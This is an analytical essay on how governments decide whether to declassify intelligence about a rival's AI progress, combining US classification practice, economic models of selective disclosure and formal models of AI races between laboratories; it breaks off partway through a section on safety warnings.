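# Strategic declassification of intelligence on rival AI progress

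## How a secret assessment becomes a public one

Strategic declassification is the deliberate public release of secret intelligence to serve a policy aim, such as warning an ally, deterring an opponent or justifying a law. It differs from unauthorised leaks and from the routine opening of old files, which in the United States happens by default after 25 years. Governments have long released intelligence on missiles, weapons programmes and invasion plans, and they now face the same choice about progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the public evidence concerns the United States and China, and most of that comes from the American side. One reason is that English-speaking intelligence agencies are comparatively open about their work, as Nilsson notes in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication* (2025), a review for a NATO-accredited research centre.

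### From raw report to estimate

Analysts start with raw reports, such as an intercepted message, a satellite image, or an agent's account of a meeting. They compare these with one another and with open sources, then write an assessment, which is a judgment of what the evidence shows. A government can publish either a raw report or an assessment, but a genuine report may be untypical, and an assessment may draw the wrong conclusion from good reports.

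American intelligence analysts write under *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose director (the DNI) heads the US intelligence agencies. They must describe how good their sources are, separate the evidence from their own assumptions and judgments, weigh rival explanations, and point out significant disagreements between agencies. They express likelihood with a fixed vocabulary of seven bands. For example, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" means 55 to 80, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99.

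Analysts separately give a confidence level (low, moderate or high) to state how good the basis for a judgment is. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Analysts confuse them too, according to a research note that the National Intelligence University, the agencies' own college, produced in 2019 and ODNI released in 2024. In the note's invented example, an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and hold that view with moderate confidence, but can't sensibly call the invasion almost certain while having low confidence in that judgment. The directive never defined the levels, and the agencies apply different criteria. All of them look first at the quality of the sources, while some also count the assumptions or consider the chance of deception. "Moderate confidence" in a published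 text is therefore less precise than it sounds, and the note suggests that many analysts choose it by default.

The same standards require analysts to ignore political preferences, but how far they still can is disputed. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that analysts are learning to keep quiet from firings and withdrawn security clearances.

The most authoritative joint assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* and the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 paper for members of Congress, describe how one is produced. Terms of reference set the questions and assign the drafting. Analysts write a draft, and the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the DNI, criticises it. Agency representatives then go through the text line by line, give each key judgment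 a confidence level, and ask the collectors whether the sources are sound. The heads of the agencies approve the result, which goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. If the public sees any part of an NIE, it is usually the key judgments, which summarise the main conclusions.

An agency that disagrees with an estimate can put its own view in the text or in a footnote. The Congressional Research Service considers this a merit of the process because it forces differences into the open. But John McLaughlin, then deputy director of central intelligence, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that estimates take a long time and that negotiation weakens their judgments. The delay matters more for AI than for most subjects because a new model can make a careful comparison obsolete within weeks.

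### Who may release it, and in what words

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules on secrecy. It defines three levels of classification by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Scientific and technological matters can be classified if they bear on national security, so intelligence on foreign AI easily qualifies.

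The official who classified a piece of information may declassify it, as may that official's successor or supervisor, or anyone the agency has authorized in writing. The DNI may declassify information about intelligence sources, methods and activities after consulting the head of the agency that produced it. The president ranks above all these officials, and the order rests on the president's constitutional authority. Jones recounts in *Out of the Shadows* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, that most senior intelligence officials and officers thought only the president could decide on the releases that preceded Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

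The order presumes that information which still meets the test for secrecy stays secret. In exceptional cases, an agency head or senior official may decide that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the likely damage. The decision is discretionary, and the order gives nobody a right to contest it in court. Nilsson's reasons for disclosure are deterrence, naming a culprit, unity among allies and the credibility of the government's message. The reasons against it are exposed sources, adversaries who adapt, and the loss of trust when published intelligence proves wrong. Jones adds that every release identifies an organisation or person on whom the United States is spying. The order bars officials from keeping a secret to avoid embarrassment or hide an error, but it has no matching clause to stop them from releasing one because it helps their case.

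Before officials release intelligence, they sanitise it, which means rewriting it so that it does not show how anyone obtained it. This protects sources and methods (the people, devices and techniques agencies use to collect intelligence). The usual product is a "tearline", which ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* defines as a portion of a report that gives the substance of a more secret one without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. An official who needs a version for a particular use may suggest wording, but the agency that wrote the original must approve it. The agency normally answers within seven days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. Tearlines go mainly to police forces, allied governments and officials with lower clearances, but the method is the same for a public text. If only a small part of a document is secret, officials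 should move that part into a classified annex for cleared readers and leave the rest open.

ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) requires the facts, judgments, confidence levels and words of probability in a sanitised version to agree with the secret original. It restricts omissions much less. Analysts should acknowledge significant contrary information, but the tearline rules let the writer drop it if it came from a sensitive source. These directives also bind only the intelligence agencies, not a White House speechwriter. A government can therefore keep every published sentence faithful and still practise selective release, which is publishing some of the relevant intelligence and withholding the rest.

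### Five forms of publication

The annual threat report is the most regular form of public assessment. US law requires one, and ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) appeared on 18 March 2026 with information up to 14 March. The National Intelligence Council prepares it with all the agencies and offers policymakers more "in a classified setting". Other governments publish threat reports too. In April 2026 Dutch intelligence warned that Russia could be ready for a conflict with NATO a year after the war in Ukraine, according to Ruitenberg's *Russia could be ready for NATO conflict year after Ukraine, Dutch warn* (2026). The fixed date is a modest safeguard because the government does not choose when to publish and readers can compare one year's report with the next. For example, Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*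 (2026) pointed out that the 2026 American report had almost nothing on AI in election interference and disinformation, which intelligence chiefs had discussed at length in 2024.

Published summaries of estimates are much rarer. By October 2007 the agencies had written hundreds of NIEs but released the key judgments of only a handful, according to a count by Mike McConnell, then the DNI, in Government Executive's *Keeping Secrets* (2008). McConnell made it policy not to declassify key judgments because he thought analysts who expect publication will write less boldly, according to a memo quoted in Aftergood's *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates* (2007). The political scientist Robert Jervis, who advised the CIA on declassification, agreed that an author starts to wonder how a sentence will read in the newspaper. Michael Tanji, who had worked on several estimates, replied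 that public opinion was never a consideration. The policy held for about six weeks, until the agencies published their key judgments on Iran's nuclear programme.

In a crisis, governments turn to one-off releases. The best-known recent case is the American and British disclosures before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. This form gives a government the most freedom because the government chooses the documents, the timing and the framing. In July 2026 President Trump published intelligence records on China and used them to support wider claims about the 2020 US election. The records contained new details about Chinese collection on American voters and about arguments among analysts, but *Trump stretches declassified China intelligence into broader 2020 election claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they did not undercut the established findings on the election. Only someone who read both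 the records and the president's claims could see how far they differed.

Testing a foreign product involves almost no spying. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese models and publishes the scores. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. There is little secret information to remove before publication, and sceptics can repeat the tests. CAISI still selects the tests and the models for comparison, but outsiders can see those choices and make different ones.

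The authorised leak is the hardest form to judge. An official with permission tells a reporter what the intelligence shows, usually anonymously. Nilsson calls this a common practice. Readers get the gist, often without a confidence level, any dissent or a text to compare with later events. In July 2026, for instance, US officials told CBS News that Russia might be increasingly willing to act provocatively on NATO territory (*U.S. intelligence agencies warn Putin could test NATO by authorizing provocative actions*, 2026). Readers of such stories can seldom tell whether the officials spoke on instructions or against their superiors' wishes.

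### What there is to know about a rival's AI

A full assessment of another country's AI would cover at least six matters, and outsiders can check some of them far better than others.

| Matter | What outsiders can check | What mostly takes secret collection |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Trade figures, company accounts, the chips inside products on sale | Smuggled chips, hidden stocks, true factory yields |
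| Computing capacity | Satellite pictures of data centres, power contracts, building permits | How many chips are running, for whom and on what |
| Released models | Scores on tests; the parameters, if the model is open-weight | What the training cost and what data went into it |
| Unreleased models | Very little beyond hints from companies and their staff | How strong they are and who has access |
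| Military use | Tenders, research papers, parades | Which systems units rely on, and how well they work |
| Intentions | Published plans, budgets, speeches | What leaders decide in private |

Distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, fits neither column. The best evidence of it may be in the logs of the company whose model the rival queried, in which case that company knows more than the public or the intelligence agencies. Public facts can also become secret when combined. Under the Obama administration's order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the individual items do not. A map of every large data centre in China, built from public permits and photographs, could in principle qualify.

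Most public figures for the capability lag, the number of months one country's best models trail another's by a stated measure, come from released models, which are the easiest to check. But the lag between released models may differ from the lag between the best models in each country's laboratories. The US government may get a limited view of unreleased American models. A presidential order of June 2026 encourages American developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). No Chinese laboratory has a comparable arrangement with the US government, which therefore depends on spying or guesswork to assess unreleased Chinese models.

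NIEs also deal with foreign developments and do not directly compare American and foreign capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A traditional NIE could therefore describe China's models in detail but omit how far they lag behind American ones. A similar omission caused trouble before the Gulf War. In late 1990, intelligence assessments predicted at least six months of war and many casualties, and several senators voted against the war largely for that reason. The ground war ended in days. A former staff member of the Senate intelligence committee later complained that nobody had told the committee about American forces, including stealth aircraft.

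A release may add little to what an attentive reader already knows about chips, data centres and released models. The Congressional Research Service finds intelligence estimates most valuable where they draw on sensitive collection, and doubts that on broad subjects they are better than the work of leading scholars, which critics can examine openly. The passages on China that Defense One quotes from the 2026 threat report are broad, calling China "the most capable competitor" and citing its large talent pool, extensive data and government money. Secret collection would add most on unreleased models, military use and private intentions. On those subjects, readers are also least able to catch an error or notice an omission, and a single published detail is most likely to reveal its source.

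Any government that holds intelligence on a rival's AI has to ask whether to publish that intelligence, what it would lose by doing so, and how a release could mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true.

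## What theory says about selective release

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how a truthful party can mislead, mostly using sellers and buyers rather than governments and citizens. In their models, a sender has evidence and cannot lie about it, but may withhold some of it. A receiver who knows that the sender has something to gain then decides what to believe. The earliest results were reassuring because withholding evidence did not help the sender.

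### When silence gives the bad news away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with a box of apples. Buyers can tell from the box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller may keep quiet or make any true statement, such as "there are at least six apples in the box". Buyers should take that to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, a seller who keeps quiet has an empty box. Every seller with apples therefore does best by giving the true number, a result economists call unravelling.

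Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

Suppose a government wants its public to believe that a rival's AI is only a few months behind. If the public knew that the government had a firm figure for the lag but published nothing, the public should conclude that the lag was as long as it could plausibly be.

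This reasoning depends on conditions that intelligence rarely meets. Receivers must be able to check each statement without effort, as a buyer can count apples, but few readers could check a claim about an unreleased Chinese model. A critique in Just Security raises this problem with the American warning in February 2022 that Russia had prepared a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, because officials showed no evidence for the claim. Receivers must also know what the sender wants. A seller always wants a higher price, but a government may want a rival to look close so that it can win money for its own programme, or far behind so that it can show its export controls work. Readers who don't know which it wants can't infer what it is withholding.

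Milgrom himself pointed out another weakness in his model, which assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that one could drop this assumption by making the number of pieces of data random and impossible to check, but he did not explore that model.

### Why secrecy breaks the result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to publish forecasts that would move their firm's share price but not its earnings. In his model, shareholders do not know whether the manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad one can keep quiet and pass for a manager with none.

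The box of apples shows how much this helps the sender. Suppose that every number from zero to 100 is equally likely, and that with probability p the seller never counted the apples and cannot prove it. Sellers who counted keep quiet if their number is below 100 × √p / (1 + √p). If p is one half, the cut-off is about 41. Buyers also value a silent seller's box at about 41 apples, because silent sellers include both those who never counted (50 apples on average) and those who counted fewer than 41 (about 21 on average). If only one seller in ten never counted, the cut-off falls to 24. If everyone counted, it falls to zero, as in Grossman's result.

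Senders in Dye's model therefore disclose more as receivers become surer that the senders hold evidence, but this does not hold in every setting. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes a chain of senders who pass evidence to successors who are unsure what evidence their predecessors could have had. As communication gets easier, those senders become more selective, until they pass on only the most persuasive kind of signal.

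An intelligence agency fits Dye's model better than most firms do, because it keeps secret what it has collected. When it says nothing about a laboratory, outsiders cannot tell whether it has no information or has information that would be awkward to release. The agency also has a legitimate reason for silence that Dye's manager lacks, since publication may expose a source. Even readers who are sure that the agency knows something therefore cannot infer that its silence hides bad news.

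*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines a similar problem with witness testimony, using the case of Alberto Gonzales, a US attorney general whose motives as a witness were still unclear some ten years later. His listeners were uncertain both about the facts and about how much he knew of them, and unravelling stops once receivers have both kinds of doubt.

### Four reports, two of them published

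A small example shows how far a selective release can move its readers. A rival is either "close" or "far", with a 50 per cent chance of each at the outset. Each report that an agency collects points the right way with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The agency holds four reports, two pointing each way, so anyone who saw all four would still put the chance of "close" at 50 per cent. But the agency wants the public to believe "close", so it publishes the two "close" reports, both genuine, and keeps the other two.

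By Bayes' rule, readers should compare how likely a given release would be if the rival were close with how likely it would be if the rival were far. These probabilities depend on how many reports readers think the agency holds.

| What the reader believes | Probability of the release if "close" | Probability of the release if "far" | Resulting belief in "close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| These two reports are all there is | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.49 / 0.58 = 84% |
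| The agency holds four | 6 × 0.49 × 0.09 = 0.2646 | 6 × 0.09 × 0.49 = 0.2646 | 50% |
| Two or four, equally likely | (0.49 + 0.2646) / 2 = 0.3773 | (0.09 + 0.2646) / 2 = 0.1773 | 0.3773 / 0.5546 = 68% |

The 6 in the middle row is the number of ways two of the four reports can point to "close". The readers in the last two rows also assume that the agency publishes every "close" report and no "far" one.

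The trusting reader's estimate is 34 points too high, even though everything the agency published was true. The reader at 68 per cent has reasoned correctly. If agencies really do hold two or four reports equally often, the rival will be close in 68 per cent of the cases where this reader sees two "close" reports. The estimate is therefore accurate on average, although it is wrong in this agency's case. The same caution leads this reader to underrate an honest agency's evidence. If an agency held only two reports, both "close", and published both, the evidence would justify an estimate of 84 per cent, but this reader would still stop at 68.

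A reader's estimate depends heavily on how many reports the agency withheld. If the reader knew that the agency had ten reports and had published every "close" one, two published reports would mean that it had withheld eight "far" ones, and the chance that the rival is close would be below 1 per cent.

A limit on how much the sender can publish makes it easier to hide unfavourable evidence. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Suppose that everyone knows the agency holds four reports but may publish no more than two, because more would endanger its sources. A reader who sees two "close" reports then learns only that at least two of the four were "close". That has a probability of 0.916 if the rival is close and 0.348 if it is far, so the reader should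 put the chance that the rival is close at 72 per cent, although the full file supports only 50. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested a game in which the sender picks verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions.

Experiments can test how many real readers are trusting. In one, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose up to two attributes. The senders expected receivers to become more suspicious if only one was disclosed, but the receivers did not.

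The example makes real intelligence look stronger than it is, because it treats the reports as independent. Two reports may come from the same agent, or from two agents who heard the same rumour. Together they should then move a reader from 50 per cent only to 70, as a single report would, rather than to 84. Analysts can usually check where a report came from, but readers of a sanitised text often can't.

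Publishing an assessment instead of the reports would help if the analysts had weighed all four reports. An honest sentence giving even odds would inform the reader better than any number of genuine reports. But officials can also be selective with assessments by leaving out doubts and dissents, as American officials did in the 2002 white paper on Iraq.

### Choosing the rule before the evidence

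Readers could interpret a release more easily if the government had committed beforehand to a rule about what it would publish. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses how a self-interested sender would use such a commitment. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially believe there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must report the outcome in full.

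An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead the judge to convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation, which returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It returns "guilty" in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, despite knowing both that 70 per cent are innocent and why the prosecutor designed the investigation that way.

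The same arithmetic applies to a legislature that will fund a crash AI programme if it thinks the rival is at least as likely to be close as far, and that initially puts the chance of a close rival at 30 per cent. An agency could commit to a system that always warns when the rival is close, but also warns in three out of seven cases when the rival is far. It would then get the money 60 per cent of the time. The legislature does learn something, because a warning means the rival is equally likely to be close or far, and no warning means it is far. But the agency has chosen the least informative rule that still secures the funding, which is an argument for Congress to fix the questions and dates by law.

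Kamenica and Gentzkow think commitment is realistic where the law requires it, as when American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the accused, or where outsiders can see which test someone ran and check the result. CAISI's tests of open-weight models could qualify if it announced them in advance. One-off releases in a crisis do not, because officials read the evidence before deciding what to publish. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can commit in this way does at least as well as in any other communication game with the same rational receiver. The 60 per cent conviction rate in their example is therefore the most that selective release can achieve against a judge who reasons well, but this limit does not apply to a trusting reader.

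Even a sincere commitment may fail if the sender can run more tests in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits to one public test but can then run others secretly and publish only the results it likes. Suppose the receiver does nothing if it puts the chance of good news below one third, takes a moderate step between one third and two thirds, and takes a strong step above two thirds. The public test leaves the receiver at one half. The sender is now tempted to run a decisive test in private, because it could publish a good result to bring about the strong step and withhold a bad one. A receiver who suspects this will discount the original public result.

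Dai and colleagues find that the suspicion does damage only when the receiver doesn't know how many extra tests the sender could run. If both sides know the limit is three, for example, the sender can run three uninformative tests and publish them all to prove it is hiding nothing. An intelligence agency can't do the same without revealing how much it can collect, which is one of the things it most wants to hide.

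### The disclosure dilemma

Unlike the models so far, *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, accounts for the drawbacks of disclosure. It describes a state that has discovered another state's violation of an international rule. Publishing the evidence brings "incrimination benefits", such as a joint response that forces the violator to comply. It also brings "adaptation costs", because the violator learns how the state found out and changes its behaviour. The book calls this trade-off a disclosure dilemma. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act against Pakistan, but the government kept the information secret.

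The dilemma arises only when disclosure would bring both a gain and a loss. A state loses little by disclosing if the target already knows about the collection method or cannot adapt to it. Publishing test scores for a downloadable Chinese model therefore poses no real dilemma, but declassifying secret reports on an unreleased model may.

Carnegie and Carson see two flaws in sanitising intelligence before release. The details that officials remove are often the ones that other governments or investigators need in order to act. Removing them also reduces credibility, because the state usually has a stake in the outcome and outsiders must rely on its word. Carnegie and Carson's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* (Good Authority, 2019) gives two American examples. The Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of nuclear tests without releasing any evidence,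 and Russia called the charge "absolutely groundless". Releasing raw intelligence evidently does not guarantee belief either. The US military released a surveillance video to support its claim that Iran had attacked oil tankers, but even allies questioned it because they could interpret the pictures in more than one way.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), writing about nuclear intelligence in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, prefer an international organisation that receives the sensitive details in confidence, checks them, and publishes only its conclusions. The organisation must be able to keep secrets and must have a reputation for unbiased technical judgment. They concede that states still choose what to hand over. An inspector who received the two "close" reports from the earlier example could confirm that both were genuine but would not know about the two that the state withheld.

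Carnegie and Carson's theory only partly fits news about a rival's AI. It is about rule-breaking, and training a better model usually breaks no rules. The theory fits accusations of chip smuggling or illicit distillation better. It also largely leaves out domestic politics. They say a leader who would win votes by publishing faces no dilemma. But a government may publish intelligence on Chinese AI mainly with its own budget or regulations in mind, and that is when it is most likely to be selective about what it releases.

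Governments may also stay quiet about violations to protect the rule being broken. Carnegie and Carson note in *Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that people who learn how many others cheat on their taxes become more inclined to cheat, and they ask when exposing violations might weaken an international rule in the same way. Silence therefore has another innocent explanation, which is a further reason not to infer the worst from it.

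### Disclosure as a threat

A government may also publish intelligence mainly for the rival to read. *Coercive Disclosure* (Riemer and Sobelman 2019) defines this practice as the systematic public disclosure of intelligence in order to coerce. Both authors are veterans of Israeli military intelligence, and most of their cases are Israeli. The release works as an "informational threat" because it shows the adversary that someone has seen its private plans. If the discloser has a record of striking first, the release also hints at an attack. The government can also publish a little at a time, increasing the pressure until the adversary changes its behavior.

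In a 2023 journal article, Riemer and Sobelman conclude that coercive disclosure can fail against an opponent that is determined or can withstand public pressure. Their cases include Turkey's campaign against Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and Israel's disclosures about the Lebanese armed group Hizballah. In September 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed the United Nations a map of three sites in Beirut where, he said, Hizballah was converting rockets into precision-guided missiles. Hizballah evacuated the sites within days, according to a senior Israeli intelligence official, and had to find new ones. But it continued the project, and Israel had limited success in getting other countries to press Iran and Hizballah to stop. In *First an Inch, then a Mile* (2022), Riemer lists weakened deterrence, escalation, ridicule and politicised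 intelligence among the risks of disclosure.

A selective release can inform its target accurately and still mislead everyone else, because the target already knows the facts behind it. Hizballah knew what was in the three buildings and could judge how much Israel had found out. A foreign public or legislature had to take the map on trust, like the readers of the two "close" reports.

Riemer and Sobelman expect exposure to do the most harm to groups that need secrecy to function and survive. A network that smuggles AI chips into China is one such group, and publishing its routes might stop it for a while. A laboratory that releases its models for anyone to download has much less to fear from exposure. If a government reveals how good that laboratory's next model is, it may frighten its own public more than the laboratory.

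## What models say about news of a rival's progress

Publishing intelligence on rival AI progress may change how laboratories behave. A laboratory that learns a competitor is close may hurry and skip safety work, while one that learns it has a long lead may take more care. Formal models of AI races are crude, but they help identify the conditions that favour each response.

### Trading safety for speed

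*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

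Suppose two teams know both capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore take precautions up to s = Δ/e without giving the other team a reason to undercut it. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Two equally capable teams take no precautions, and a lead of 1 or more allows full safety.

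If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and can afford precautions. Only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its competitor is also weak. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls with the square of μ, but the chance that they are close to each other falls only in proportion to μ. Armstrong and colleagues call the result "the curse of too much information". Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

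| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. In 2013 the paper could describe AI teams as close to that state, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Laboratories now test their own models constantly, so a release would realistically move them from knowing only their own capability to knowing their rivals' as well. At high enmity and high μ, where skill matters much more than cutting corners, this nearly triples the risk, from 8 to 23 per cent. At lower enmity and low μ, it reduces the risk from 56 to 42 per cent.

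### When luck matters

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies two states with the same choice between safety and speed, but adds luck. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 95 per cent at m = 6.

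Publishing both states' capabilities makes them compete less if they discover they are far apart, but makes them cut precautions to win if they discover they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition at about m = 6. Below that, skipping precautions improves a state's chances too little to justify the danger, and states that know they are close become careful more quickly than states that are guessing.

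These results are averages over every gap that chance might produce. A government considering a release already has an estimate of the actual gap, which matters more to its decision than the average does. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect publication to increase the laggard's risk-taking if the gap is small and reduce it if the gap is large. They illustrate the small gap with the American response to Sputnik, and the large one with the many states that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Secrecy did harm in the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed it was far behind. These cases are weak tests of the model because prestige, treaties and alliances also shaped what each state did.

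Decisiveness is hard to measure, so Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how soon and how confidently competitors expect results. In 2023 they warned against hype about language models because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that many researchers and decision-makers expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within ten years, meaning AI that would match the most competent humans in every field. By that test, AI has moved towards the range where public knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger.

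### Ahead, level or behind

A release may report that the rival is level, behind or ahead, and laboratories have different reasons to respond to each.

In a decisive race, the most dangerous news is that the rival is level, because even the smallest cut in precautions may then decide the winner. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), an older paper on commercial research, cites a similar finding that firms are most willing to increase their research effort when they are close to each other.

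News that the rival is far behind allows the leader to be careful, but the leader may keep racing anyway. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the best AI is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms can keep racing however large the gap between them. If it is high enough, the leader may pause until safety research catches up. But a leader that is already far ahead of safety research keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting.

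News that the rival is ahead has the least predictable effect, because a laboratory may speed up if it can still catch up and give up if it can't. The effect also depends on how hostile the competitors are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, related work by Stafford's group finds that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Telling a bitter opponent that it is hopelessly behind may therefore not make it more cautious. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links trailing to less safe choices.

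Laboratories regularly learn of their rivals' progress from published rankings of AI models. A ranking that gives only the order omits the size of the gap, which drives the choice of safety level in Armstrong's model. Rankings also usually measure finished performance, which in that model is capability minus precautions, so a laboratory can climb by skipping safety work. Its competitors can't tell whether it has become more skilful or more reckless. If they respond by cutting their own precautions a little, and the first laboratory then cuts again, the race moves gradually towards the dangerous outcome.

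The leader in Armstrong's model responds only to the team in second place. If the leading American laboratory already has an American competitor close behind, news of a Chinese laboratory further back should not change what the leader does. The news matters if the Chinese laboratory turns out to be in second place, or if the leader minds losing to a Chinese competitor more than to an American one. The model excludes the second possibility because it assumes equal enmity between all teams.

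### Information that supports restraint

Transparency looks better once competitors can respond to each other over time. In a second version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm sees its rival's new capabilities only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys them. Both firms start by developing no faster than safety research advances, and each will race if it discovers the other has cheated. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so at intermediate risk, restraint is stable only if the delay is below some limit. If the risk is low, restraint fails however short the delay is, and if the risk is high enough, restraint can survive any delay.

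Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. If so, releasing American intelligence on unreleased Chinese models would shorten the time in which a Chinese laboratory could cheat unseen. It would not stop an American laboratory from cheating, since the Chinese would see no more than before. The release would also have to be predictable, because a disclosure can't deter a laboratory that doesn't expect it.

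Intelligence can also show that a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that stops cannot resume, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the delay tends to be too long, both firms may race until disaster, because neither can expect the other to follow its example in time. But if the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, faster detection can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and so eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early.

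Whether a rival intends to race may matter more than how good its models are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the case for an American race to AGI rests on four assumptions, one of which is that another actor is racing or soon will be. Advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. On that view, intelligence about the rival's intentions could not change the decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that each side's conduct affects the other's and that cooperation would serve both better. If they are right, publishing good evidence that China was not racing would weaken the case for racing, even if Chinese models were close to the best American ones.

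### When a safety warning reveals progress

A warning about danger may reveal progress even if it contains no performance figures. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that privately learns how advanced its research is and whether its AI has a dangerous capability. If the laboratory finds a danger, it can publish verifiable evidence of it or keep quiet. Defenders, such as firms that patch software, use the warning to reduce the risk of an accident. A rival laboratory also reads the warning and decides whether to speed up.

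The rival draws two inferences from a sender's report of a dangerous finding. The first is that the danger is real, so rushing is riskier than the rival thought. The second is that the sender is probably advanced, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, and this gives the rival more to gain by catching up. In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and the rival gains by accelerating if it believes there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the sender is advanced.

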